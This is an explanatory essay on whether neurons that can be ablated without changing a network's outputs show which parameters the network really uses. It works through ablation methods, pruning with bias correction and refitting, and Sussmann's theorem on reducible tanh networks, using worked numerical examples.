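# Whether removable neurons show which parameters a neural network uses

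## Neurons, parameters and the inference from deletion to disuse

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Training changes those constants a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples, so no person chooses the final values. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from these values how the network arrives at its answers. One of their simplest tools is deletion, which means removing one piece of the trained network and checking whether the outputs change. Often they barely change. Whether this shows that the piece was unused, and whether the pieces left after thorough deletion are the ones the network really uses, depends largely on what "unused" means. The word has at least three meanings that are easy to confuse.

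### A network small enough to write out

The smallest network with all the relevant parts takes one number x and returns one number:

f(x) = v₁·s(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·s(w₂x + b₂) + … + vₕ·s(wₕx + bₕ)

Each of the h terms is a neuron (many papers write "unit"). Neuron i multiplies the input by an incoming weight wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ and applies a fixed nonlinear function s. The result, s(wᵢx + bᵢ), is the neuron's activation on that input. An outgoing weight vᵢ scales the activation, and the output is the sum of the scaled activations. The neurons form a hidden layer, so called because it lies between input and output. A parameter is one trained number, either a weight or a bias, so each neuron here has three and the network has 3h. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, analyses the same network with the hyperbolic tangent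 as s and one extra bias at the output, which makes 3h + 1 parameters.

For arithmetic by hand a simpler s is better: the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take three ReLU neurons:

| Neuron | w | b | v | Activation at x = −2 | Activation at x = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
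| 3 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the network was trained to return the absolute value of x on the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Neuron 1 handles the positive inputs and neuron 2 handles the negative ones. Neuron 3 has activation 0 on all five inputs because x − 3 is always negative. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from their targets. Here it is the mean squared difference, which is 0 for this network.

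Deleting a neuron, often called ablating it, means replacing its activation and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The replacement may be zero, the neuron's mean activation, or its activation on some other input. If the replacement is zero, deleting neuron 1 changes the outputs at x = 1 and x = 2 to 0 and raises the loss from 0 to (1 + 4)/5 = 1. Deleting neuron 2 has the same effect for negative x, while deleting neuron 3 has no effect on the outputs. A neuron is removable if deleting it leaves the outputs unchanged within a stated tolerance on stated inputs, so neuron 3 is removable.

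The definition has to specify the inputs because the result can change with them. At x = 5 the full network returns 5 + 2·2 = 9, and without neuron 3 it returns 5. The tolerance can also decide whether a neuron counts as removable, as an example from the late 1980s shows. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, trained a network with two hidden neurons and four on/off inputs. The network had to turn its output on if the first two inputs were on and also, as an exception to that rule, if all four were off. One neuron came to respond to the rule and the other to the exception. Without the exception neuron the network still gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right, so that neuron counts as removable only if the tolerance allows one error in sixteen.

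Each neuron also has many parameters. In a network that takes a 28-by-28-pixel image as input, passes it through a single layer of 100 hidden neurons and sorts it into ten classes, each hidden neuron has 784 incoming weights, one bias and ten outgoing weights, or 795 parameters. A deletion test gives one result for the whole neuron, so anyone who concludes from it that the neuron's parameters were unused is applying that one result to all 795.

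### Why the question arises

Trained networks tend to have more parameters than their tasks seem to need. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) point out in *Frivolous Units* that the parameters often outnumber the training examples by several orders of magnitude, yet networks with more neurons per layer generalise as well as or better than narrower ones. Engineers have long relied on this surplus to prune networks, i.e. permanently delete parts so that the networks are smaller and need less computation. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) starts from this practice and examines what makes a neuron redundant, given that so many weights and neurons can be removed with limited loss of performance.

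Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of a neuron as the network's error without it minus the error with it, and repeatedly removed the least relevant one. In their simulations, removing a hidden neuron often left performance above the required standard even with no further training. This early result was surprising because networks with too many hidden neurons were expected to memorise their training set and use all of those neurons. Researchers have used deletion to understand networks for nearly as long as they have used it to improve them. Mozer and Smolensky wanted smaller networks that generalise better, but they also hoped that a trimmed "skeleton" would be simple enough to describe by a few rules.

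Some deletions harm a network, and a few ruin its performance. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, added noise to the input of language models, ranked neurons by how far their activations moved, and then set the top-ranked activations to zero one after another. In Gemma-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, three deletions raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹ on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. The paper counts elements of several kinds of component as neurons, not only elements of a hidden layer, so the figure does not carry over directly to the neurons defined above. Still, a small deletion can severely damage a large network. Because the effect of deletion varies from part to part, a deletion test looks like a way to sort the used parts from the unused ones.

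### The argument in four steps

Set out as an argument, the inference runs as follows.

1. Deleting the neuron leaves the outputs unchanged.
2. A part whose deletion changes nothing did no work.
3. A part that did no work consists of unused parameters.
4. So the parameters left after all such deletions are the network's true set.

The first step is an experimental result, and the second is an interpretation of it. The third step moves from a neuron to the numbers that define it, and the fourth moves from single neurons to the whole network. In the three-neuron example, the argument ends with six numbers, which are the weights and biases of neurons 1 and 2.

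Researchers do write this way, at least as far as the second step. In the 2019 version of their paper, Casper and colleagues write that a perfectly removable unit "may as well not exist". They only wanted to explain why extra width does no harm, which requires only that a narrower network could compute nearly the same function. They did not claim that the remaining neurons were the true ones.

Interpretability researchers come closer to the fourth step. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small language model (67 million parameters, four layers) into many simple pieces and looks for the "subset" of pieces that is necessary and sufficient for the output on a given input. (The paper puts "subset" in quotation marks because each piece is a component of a weight matrix and may overlap with others, so the pieces do not divide the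 stored numbers into separate groups.) Its premise is that if the network does not use some parameters on an input, it should be possible to delete them on that input without harm. Step 2 relies on the converse, which infers disuse from harmless deletion.

An earlier method from the same line of work closes the gap by definition. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, give each piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. They then multiply the piece by

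m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1, and require the output to stay approximately the same whatever r is. A piece with g = 1 has m = 1 and stays whole. A piece with g = 0 has m = r, so it must be possible to shrink it by any amount, or remove it, without effect. Importance here simply is resistance to deletion, and a piece that resists no deletion has none. The requirement also covers every combination of values of r across the pieces, so that unimportant pieces have to be dispensable together as well as one at a time.

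That last condition bears on the phrase "all such deletions" in step 4. Casper and colleagues warn that neurons that can be removed individually may not be removable together, because neurons interact. Outputs can change abruptly as deletions accumulate. When asked for the capital of France, one of the models that Qin and colleagues tested gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 after one deletion and 0.46 after a second, and "Paris" was still its first choice both times. After a third deletion, the probability was 0.000005. The most favourable reading of step 4 is therefore that someone deletes a whole group of neurons at once and the outputs don't change.

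### Three senses of "unused"

Steps 2 and 3 both depend on whether a part was "in use", which could mean three different things. The labels below are not standard terms in the field and are used only to distinguish these meanings.

A part is *idle* if it makes no difference to the outputs of the intact network. Neuron 3 is idle on inputs from −2 to 2 because it always passes on 0. Idleness, like removability, is relative to a set of inputs. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues consider idleness one input at a time. They point out that when a ReLU neuron's activation is zero on some input, its parameters have no downstream effect on that input, whatever they do on others.

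A parameter, or a combination of parameters, is *unconstrained* if it could take other values without changing the outputs. If w₁ is doubled and v₁ halved, neuron 1 contributes ½·s(2x), which for a ReLU equals s(x). Neuron 1 is in use, but two of its parameters can change together without changing any output. Such a change is a free direction. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have free directions of the same kind. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, where two matrices affect the output only through their product. The paper describes many of a network's parameters as not involved in its computation, but it counts the ways in which parameters can vary freely, singly or together, rather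 than the parameters that are idle. In the simplest case, subtracting that count from the number of stored parameters gives an effective parameter count.

A part of a trained network is *spare* if further training could give it new work without harming the work it already does. If someone later wanted different outputs for inputs above 3, training could change v₃ to produce them without changing the outputs for inputs from −2 to 2. Mozer and Smolensky use "spare" differently, for hidden neurons beyond the number a task needs, which help the network learn quickly before trimming starts.

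The three facts can all be true of the same neuron, as they are of neuron 3. It is idle on the training inputs, changing its bias from −3 to −300 would not affect the outputs on those inputs, and it could be used for new work. The first two senses are also linked more generally. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (2026), a mathematical study of networks whose activation function raises its input to a fixed power, calls a neuron inactive when zero weights keep it out of the computation. Removing such a neuron doesn't change the function, so its remaining nonzero weights can vary freely. But the three are still separate claims that need separate tests. Idleness is about the trained network as it stands, constraint is about which other parameter settings would give the same outputs, and spareness is about what happens under more training.

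### What a true set would have to be

The conclusion in step 4 refers to *the* true set, which must be more than a smaller network that happens to work. The parameters in the set must by themselves produce the original network's function, on the stated inputs and within the stated tolerance. The set must also contain no unused parameters, since otherwise the same argument would apply again and shrink it further. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives a strict standard for a related idea, the rank of a network, which is the smallest number of hidden neurons that can implement exactly the same function. However, rank allows any adjustment of the remaining weights, whereas the argument concerns what is left when the deletions are the only change.

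The set must also be unique. Two investigators who test the same network on the same inputs but delete neurons in different orders should finish with the same parameters. Otherwise, neither has grounds to call their result the true one. Uniqueness should disregard relabelling, since swapping neurons 1 and 2 in the formula changes the list of parameters but not the function. For the hyperbolic tangent network, a theorem that Farrugia-Roberts takes from work by Sussmann in 1992 comes close to guaranteeing this kind of uniqueness. If no smaller network computes the function, then any two parameter settings of that size that compute it differ only in the order of the neurons and in sign flips. A flip reverses the signs of all three of a neuron's parameters, which leaves the function unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). So it is not absurd to demand a unique set, at least for networks of this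 kind.

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues offered their pieces as strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

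## What a deletion test measures

The argument starts from the claim that deleting a neuron leaves the outputs unchanged. This claim is incomplete until the investigator specifies which inputs to test, what value to substitute for the neuron's output, whether other weights may change to compensate, how to measure the change in outputs, and how much change to allow. Whether a given neuron counts as removable can depend on these choices.

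### The replacement value

A neuron whose activation is 2.5 on every input of interest and whose outgoing weight is 1 always adds 2.5 to the output. Zero deletion replaces the activation with zero, which lowers the output by 2.5 on each of these inputs. Mean deletion replaces it with the neuron's mean activation, and resample deletion replaces it with the neuron's activation on another input chosen at random. Both replacements are 2.5, so the output doesn't change.

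The network in effect uses this neuron as a bias. Without its contribution, every output would be 2.5 too low, but its activation carries no information about the input. Adding 2.5 to the output bias and removing the neuron would leave the network's function unchanged. Mean and resample deletion cannot detect this kind of use, because the replacement contributes exactly what the original did. With either method, step 2 of the argument (a part whose deletion changes nothing did no work) therefore holds for the constant neuron only if "work" means responding to the input.

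Most neurons vary, and then all three deletions have some effect. If a neuron feeds straight into the output with outgoing weight v, and its activation has mean μ and variance σ², the average squared change in the output is:

| Replacement | Average squared change | Activation 2 on half the inputs, 3 on the other half, v = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | v²(μ² + σ²) | 6.5 |
| Mean | v²σ² | 0.25 |
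| Resample | 2v²σ² | 0.5 |

The μ² term is the steady part of the contribution, and σ² is the part that varies with the input. Zero deletion removes both. Resampling causes twice as much error as replacing the contribution with its mean, because the replacement value also varies, independently of the input.

In a deeper network, the replacement value also passes through later layers, which may never have received such a value in training. The mean may not be typical of a neuron's activations. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half the inputs and 5 on the other half, its mean is 2.5, a value it never takes. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) tries the most common activation instead. Zero can be just as atypical. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an irrelevant component can push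 later, relevant ones outside their usual range. In its experiments, a reduced model needed more components to perform well when zeros rather than means replaced the missing ones.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways that replacing an activation can damage a network's performance. The network loses the information the activation carried about the input, and it may also receive false information from the replacement, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average, because the damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from constants, which cannot be lower than the minimum.

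Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". The components were attention heads and MLP blocks (each a hidden layer with its incoming and outgoing weights). For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. Since all of these replacements remove the same information, Li and Janson attribute the excess entirely to spoofing. On that reading, most of the damage from zero deletion on this task came from inserting a zero, rather than from losing the component's information. However, replacing the constant neuron's output with the best constant, 2.5, does no damage, so their method measures how much the network relies on what a component conveys about the input,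 but not how much it relies on a steady contribution.

### Twelve nearly constant neurons

Something very like the constant neuron occurs in a real language model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the answer margin, which is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the other letter. Yavuz then searched two layers for neurons that lowered the margin when set to zero and kept twelve: the six with the largest measured effects and six more that ranked highest on an estimate that takes less compute. Yavuz made all the replacements at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

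Setting the twelve activations to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The chosen group also passed two other checks that researchers might take as signs of a real mechanism. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect, and zeroing the same twelve lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the activations with their values on other questions about capitals, or with the mean of those values, the margin changed by at most 1%.

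The activations explain the gap. Their median magnitude was 2.53, while their median deviation from the neuron's own mean on the other questions was 0.12. Zeroing such a neuron therefore changes its activation by about twenty times its typical variation between questions. The margin depended on these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information specific to the question, such as the fact that the answer was Paris.

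The removable neurons may still carry other information, such as the format of the prompt. Every prompt had the same two-option format, so the activation of a neuron that responds to the format would look constant across these questions. Its mean over ordinary text could be quite different, and replacing the activation with that mean might well lower the margin. The term "mean deletion" is therefore incomplete unless the investigator says which inputs the mean covers.

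The study is small, and Yavuz describes the results as pilot-scale. It used one model for this task and drew only one random comparison group per question. The twelve neurons also got in because zeroing them had an effect, a rule that favours large, steady activations, so the result does not indicate how common such neurons are. (In the paper's second study, on two-step questions, values from other questions did about as much damage as zeros in one model.)

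### How often zero and mean deletion agree

Zero deletion and mean deletion agree more in broader comparisons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they identified the attention heads and whole MLP blocks that scored as important on at least half of the examples, and did the same separately for individual neurons. They then deleted each task's set and measured accuracy on all six tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, the accuracy lost under zero deletion and under mean deletion had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and blocks, and 0.86 or 0.80 for neurons, depending on the scoring method.

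The main conclusions held under both kinds of deletion, but the sizes of the effects changed. With one scoring method and zero as the replacement, deleting a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points more than deleting another task's neurons. With the mean as the replacement, the average difference was 36 points. Losses under the two kinds of deletion can differ in size like this and still be highly correlated. The correlation would be perfect even if every loss under mean deletion were exactly half the loss under zero deletion.

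These results do not conflict with Yavuz's, because Li and Subramani's selection method tends to exclude neurons with constant activations. Both of their scoring methods multiply a sensitivity by the difference between the neuron's activation on the original input and on an altered one. A neuron that has the same activation on both inputs scores zero, even if the output depends heavily on that activation. The choice between setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its mean matters most for these constant neurons, which Li and Subramani are therefore unlikely to have deleted.

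*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this explanation. It compares the two deletions on grammar tests in seven language models. In five of them, the average activations were close to zero, so the two replacement values were nearly the same, and the correlation between the resulting losses was at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

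Zero and mean deletion can also give similar results for attention heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), deleting the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems lowered performance on those problems by 40.6 when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3 when they were replaced with means. That difference is within the spread between samples. So the two methods often agree in practice, but we can't assume they will for a particular neuron without checking its mean.

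### Adjusting the other weights

All the tests so far leave the remaining weights unchanged. The smallest departure from this is a bias correction, which removes the neuron and adds its average contribution, v·μ, to the bias it feeds into. This gives the same outputs as mean deletion, but the network has one fewer neuron. The blog post *Train first VS prune first in neural networks* applies this rule to a small network that sorts points on a spiral, removing the neurons whose activations vary least. The map of the network's answers looked the same afterwards. A commenter warns that removing low-variation neurons can still affect the output, because large weights further on can amplify small variations. For example, an activation with a standard deviation of 0.01 and an outgoing weight of 1,000 contributes a term with a standard deviation of 10 to the next layer's input.

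The correction can make an enormous difference when many neurons go at once. Behera, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *SARATHI*, removed neurons from the hidden layers of OPT-2.7B, a language model whose perplexity was 12.47 when intact:

| Neurons removed | Perplexity without bias correction | Perplexity with bias correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 47.06 | 13.25 |
| 30% | 132.00 | 15.61 |
| 40% | 2,082 | 18.98 |

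Without the correction, the missing 40% would seem indispensable. Most of the damage came from losing their average contribution, which a few adjusted biases can replace. The remaining damage is not negligible, since 18.98 is still about 50% higher than 12.47.

A constant cannot replace the part of a neuron's contribution that varies with the input, but other neurons sometimes can. Suppose neuron P has activations 1, 2 and 3 on three inputs, neuron Q has activations 2, 4 and 6, and both have outgoing weight 1. Together they contribute 3, 6 and 9. Mean deletion fixes Q's activation at 4, which changes the total to 5, 6 and 7. But if P's outgoing weight is changed to 3, P alone contributes 3, 6 and 9. Q is redundant, meaning that its activation can be computed from other neurons in its layer, so the network can drop it once their outgoing weights are adjusted. Q is not removable in the sense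 of the first step, which allows no adjustment.

In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) removed single weights from a network and refitted the rest, a method they called Optimal Brain Surgeon. Near a minimum of the loss, a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Removing weight w_q sets entry q of δ to −w_q, and the method chooses the other entries to minimize the rise. The rise is then w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq).

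Which weight looks most dispensable can depend on whether the remaining weights are adjusted after a deletion. Suppose two weights both equal 1, and changing them by δ₁ and δ₂ raises the loss by ½(δ₁² + 1.8δ₁δ₂ + δ₂²). Removing the second weight means δ₂ = −1. The loss then rises by 0.5 if the first weight stays at 1, but by only 0.095 if it moves to 1.9. Suppose a third weight equals 0.8 and doesn't interact with the other two, so removing it raises the loss by ½·0.8² = 0.32 with or without adjustment. The third weight looks more dispensable than the second without adjustment, and less dispensable with it. Hassibi and Stork report that simpler pruning methods "often remove the wrong weights".

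Refitting also helps in modern language models. Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *COEC*, removed 30% of the hidden neurons and groups of attention heads from Qwen2.5-32B. With the same parts removed, perplexity was 13.90 when they left the remaining weights unchanged and 9.64 when they rotated and rescaled them. They restricted the adjustment because unrestricted refitting tends to overfit the small sample of text used for it.

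After such an adjustment, the remaining parameters are no longer a subset of the original network's. The weight of 1.9 in the example is new, and even a bias correction changes a stored value. A test with refitting therefore shows whether a similar network could work without the part, but it doesn't show what the trained network used.

### The yardstick

"The outputs are unchanged" can mean several things. The table lists common yardsticks, roughly from weak to strong.

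| Yardstick | What has to stay the same | A change it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy | The number of correct answers | New errors on some inputs, with as many corrections on others |
| Average loss | The average penalty | Larger penalties on some inputs, smaller ones on others |
| Share of labels unchanged | The top-ranked answer on each tested input | A fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 |
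| Divergence between output distributions | Every probability on each tested input | Any change on untested inputs |
| Equality of functions | The output on every possible input | None |

The order is only rough because neither of the middle two implies the other. A network's loss can rise while all its labels stay the same, and some labels can change while its loss does not. Divergence is stricter than both. It measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is never negative, so differences on separate inputs cannot cancel out. An average divergence of zero therefore means the probabilities are identical on every tested input, but the average can be small even when damage on rare inputs is severe.

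The constant neuron shows that a deletion can change a network's function without changing its loss. Suppose the intact network overshoots every target by 1.25. Zeroing the neuron lowers each output by 2.5, so the network now undershoots every target by 1.25. The mean squared loss is 1.5625 before and after, so a test based on loss would count the neuron as perfectly removable.

A deletion can also change a classifier's outputs without changing its average loss. Suppose a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on one input and 0.6 on another, and a deletion swaps the two figures. The average loss and accuracy stay the same, as do the labels if there are two classes, but the probabilities change on both inputs. With three or more classes, the usual loss also ignores how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. If a squared loss is exactly 0 before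 and after the deletion, the outputs on the tested inputs are the same, because both networks match every target. The network for the absolute value of x in the first example meets this condition, but the deletion still changes its output at x = 5, which was not tested.

One deletion can also do less harm than another by average loss but more by average accuracy. Yu and colleagues compared two ways of pruning Llama-3.1-8B by 30%. The first gave a perplexity of 14.35 and an average accuracy of 47.4% on seven sets of questions. The second gave a better perplexity, 11.89, but a lower accuracy, 44.8%. Behera and colleagues found a similar reversal in Llama-3-8B, where the variant with a perplexity of 8.70 scored 54.4% and the one with 9.04 scored 58.5%.

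A deletion test can compare the network's outputs after deletion with the correct answers or with the intact network's outputs. The two comparisons can give opposite results for a neuron that makes the network worse, because deleting it improves the loss against the correct answers but moves the outputs away from the original ones. Li and Janson use the intact model's predictions, which suits the question of what this network computes. Some effective parameter counts use a similar comparison, called behavioural loss. An engineer who wants a smaller network that works well has more reason to use the correct answers.

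### The tolerance

The last choice is how much change to ignore. Yavuz first planned to count a set of neurons as effective if zeroing it cut the answer margin by at least half. In the pilot, none of the 4,096 possible subsets of the twelve neurons did so, and Yavuz replaced the rule with thresholds relative to the effect of the whole group. Since the preferred letter changes only when the margin has fallen by all of its value, none of those deletions changed the model's choice between the two options either. Whether the twelve neurons are jointly removable on those questions therefore depends on the test:

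| Replacement | Yardstick | Tolerance | Removable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Answer margin | 10% | No |
| Zero | Answer margin | 50% | Yes |
| Zero | Preferred letter | No change | Yes |
| Values from other questions | Answer margin | 10% | Yes |

Neurons that each fall within a tolerance when zeroed alone can exceed it when zeroed together. Zeroing all twelve neurons reduced the margin by 27%. Their effects were almost additive, so each neuron accounted on average for a little over 2% of the margin. An average member of the group would therefore pass a tolerance of 5% per neuron.

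A measurement also cannot support a tolerance of exactly zero, because a measured change of 0 may only mean that the true change is smaller than the rounding. Yavuz had to repeat the study with 32-bit numbers because 16-bit numbers were too coarse to measure the effects of single neurons. Showing that a deletion changes nothing at all requires an argument from the weights. This is easy for neuron 3 in the first example, since its activation is exactly 0 for every x up to 3.

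## Switched-off, constant, duplicate and silent neurons

Some patterns in the weights prove that a network has more neurons than its function requires. Mathematicians have a complete list of these patterns for the small network written out at the start, with an extra output bias c and tanh as its activation function. Tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

Sussmann proved in 1992 that a smaller network of this kind can compute exactly the same function if and only if at least one of four conditions holds. A network is reducible if it meets any of these conditions and irreducible otherwise. The table follows Farrugia-Roberts, who builds on Sussmann's theorem.

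| Condition | Kind of neuron | How to drop neuron i without changing the function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vᵢ = 0 | Switched off | Remove it |
| wᵢ = 0 | Constant | Remove it and add vᵢ·tanh(bᵢ) to c |
| wᵢ = wⱼ and bᵢ = bⱼ | Duplicate | Remove it and add vᵢ to vⱼ |
| wᵢ = −wⱼ and bᵢ = −bⱼ | Mirror image | Remove it and subtract vᵢ from vⱼ |

### Seven neurons where one would do

The following network, with c = 0, contains all four kinds. The last two columns show whether each neuron is removable on its own, with a tolerance of zero.

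| Neuron | w | b | v | Contribution | Zero deletion | Mean deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3·tanh(2x + 1) | No | No |
| B | 2 | 1 | −1 | −tanh(2x + 1) | No | No |
| C | −2 | −1 | 1 | −tanh(2x + 1) | No | No |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.92 | No | Yes |
| E | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| F | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3·tanh(4x) | No | No |
| G | 4 | 0 | −3 | −3·tanh(4x) | No | No |

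A, B and C together contribute (3 − 1 − 1)·tanh(2x + 1), F and G cancel, and D adds 0.92. The function is therefore 0.92 + tanh(2x + 1), which needs only one neuron and an output bias, with four parameters in total instead of 22. Six of the seven neurons are surplus, but zero deletion detects only one of them and mean deletion detects two.

Farrugia-Roberts gives a procedure that finds all six from the weights, without test inputs. It folds constant neurons into the output bias, merges neurons whose incoming weights and biases are identical or exact negatives of each other, and then drops any merged neuron whose outgoing weight is zero. Sorting the neurons takes most of the time, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of neurons.

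F and G form a zero-sum group, which means they have the same incoming weight and bias, and their outgoing weights add up to zero. Deleting both therefore doesn't change the function. Deleting F alone leaves −3·tanh(4x) uncancelled, which shifts the output by up to 3 in either direction, although the function only ranges from −0.08 to 1.92. A single deletion makes F look like one of the most important neurons in the network. Yet the function would be the same if F and G both had an incoming weight of 40 instead of 4, or any other shared value.

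Testing groups of neurons would detect this pair, but the number of neurons left can depend on which group is deleted. Suppose four neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, and their outgoing weights are 2, 1, 1 and −2. One investigator deletes the neurons with weights 2 and −2 and keeps two neurons with weight 1 each. Another deletes those with weights 1, 1 and −2 and keeps a single neuron with weight 2. Both preserve the function exactly, and neither can delete any more neurons without changing it.

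Deleting neurons one at a time, and only when their contribution is exactly zero, avoids this problem. In a network with one hidden layer, the neurons' contributions are added together, so whether one contributes nothing doesn't depend on which others remain, and the order of deletion makes no difference. However, this method leaves every duplicate and every zero-sum group in place.

### Removable without being redundant, and the reverse

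Casper and colleagues prove that a neuron can be removable without being redundant, and vice versa. They double the width of a narrow network in three ways that leave its outputs unchanged. The table illustrates this for a last hidden layer that began with one neuron, which had an outgoing weight of 1 and activations of 1, 0 and 1 on three inputs.

| Activations of neuron 1 | Activations of neuron 2 | Outgoing weights | Is neuron 2 removable? | Is neuron 2 redundant? |
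| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 and 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 and 0 | Yes | No |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 5 and −4 | No | Yes |

In the middle row, neuron 2 responds to the one input for which neuron 1's activation is 0, so no multiple of neuron 1's activation can reproduce that response. The response doesn't affect the output, however, because neuron 2's outgoing weight is 0.

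The bottom row comes from a general recipe. If the original outgoing weight is θ, the two copies get weights ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b), which add up to θ for any b. With θ = 1 and b = 9, the weights are 5 and −4. Deleting the second copy changes the outputs from 1, 0, 1 to 5, 0, 5, and deleting the first changes them to −4, 0, −4. Neither copy is removable, but merging them into one neuron with weight 5 − 4 = 1 leaves the outputs unchanged. With b = 99, the weights are 50 and −49, so either deletion does at least ten times as much damage, while merging is still exact. The damage from deleting a duplicate therefore doesn't show whether the network needs two copies.

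Constructions like these prove only that such networks are possible. Training often includes a penalty on the squares of the weights, which would discourage 5 and −4, since their squares add up to 41. Two copies with weight ½ each have squares that add up to only 0.5. But they fail the deletion test as well, because losing either one halves the output. (Casper and colleagues also look for both kinds of neuron in trained networks, and find them.)

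### What Sussmann's theorem fixes

Merging a tanh network's neurons in different orders leads to the same small network, except for the order of its neurons and sign flips, whereas deleting groups of neurons can lead to different small networks. Merge order doesn't matter because irreducible tanh networks with the same function differ only in neuron order and sign flips.

This is because a sum of tanh neurons varies with x if none of them is switched off or constant and no two are duplicates or mirror images. Subtracting one of the two networks from the other gives 0 everywhere, so each neuron in the first must have a partner in the second that cancels it. An irreducible network with h neurons therefore has exactly 2ʰ·h! equivalent settings of its own size, which is 8 for two neurons and 48 for three. These settings are isolated points, so no path of equivalent settings connects them.

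The strongest case for a true set of parameters is that anyone who fully reduces the seven-neuron network ends with w = 2, b = 1, v = 1 and c = 0.92, or with the sign-flipped version of the same neuron. The fourth step of the argument requires this uniqueness. However, the combination of w, b and v appears only after merging, not through deletions alone, because none of the seven original neurons has these values or the flipped ones.

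The guarantee also holds only if both networks have one hidden layer of tanh neurons and give exactly the same output for every real number x.

### Which of two identical neurons was unused?

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't determine which neuron in the original network was surplus. The copies with weights 5 and −4 amount to one neuron with weight 1, and an investigator gets the same result by keeping either copy and changing its weight to 1. One could call the copy with −4 surplus because it works against the total, but that reason wouldn't apply if both weights were ½.

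A reducible network can even swap the roles of two neurons without changing its function along the way. Farrugia-Roberts describes the steps. In this example, neuron 2 is blank at the start:

| Stage | Neuron 1 (w, b, v) | Neuron 2 (w, b, v) | Removable by zero deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | Neuron 2 |
| Neuron 2 copies the incoming values | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 0 | Neuron 2 |
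| Halfway through the transfer | 2, 1, 1.5 | 2, 1, 1.5 | Neither |
| Transfer complete | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 3 | Neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 goes blank | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 3 | Neuron 1 |

While neuron 2's outgoing weight is 0, its incoming weight and bias can change freely. Once they match neuron 1's, outgoing weight can shift from one neuron to the other, and the function remains 3·tanh(2x + 1) as long as the two outgoing weights sum to 3. Farrugia-Roberts proves that moves like these connect all the equivalent settings of a reducible network by paths made of straight segments, along which the function never changes. Seven segments are enough if half of the neurons could compute the same function.

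The loss is the same all along such a path, so the data can't be used to choose between points on it. Statisticians have the same difficulty when they try to calculate standard errors for weights. McInerney and Burke (2026) warn in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* that redundant hidden neurons can interfere with computing the matrix used to obtain those errors.

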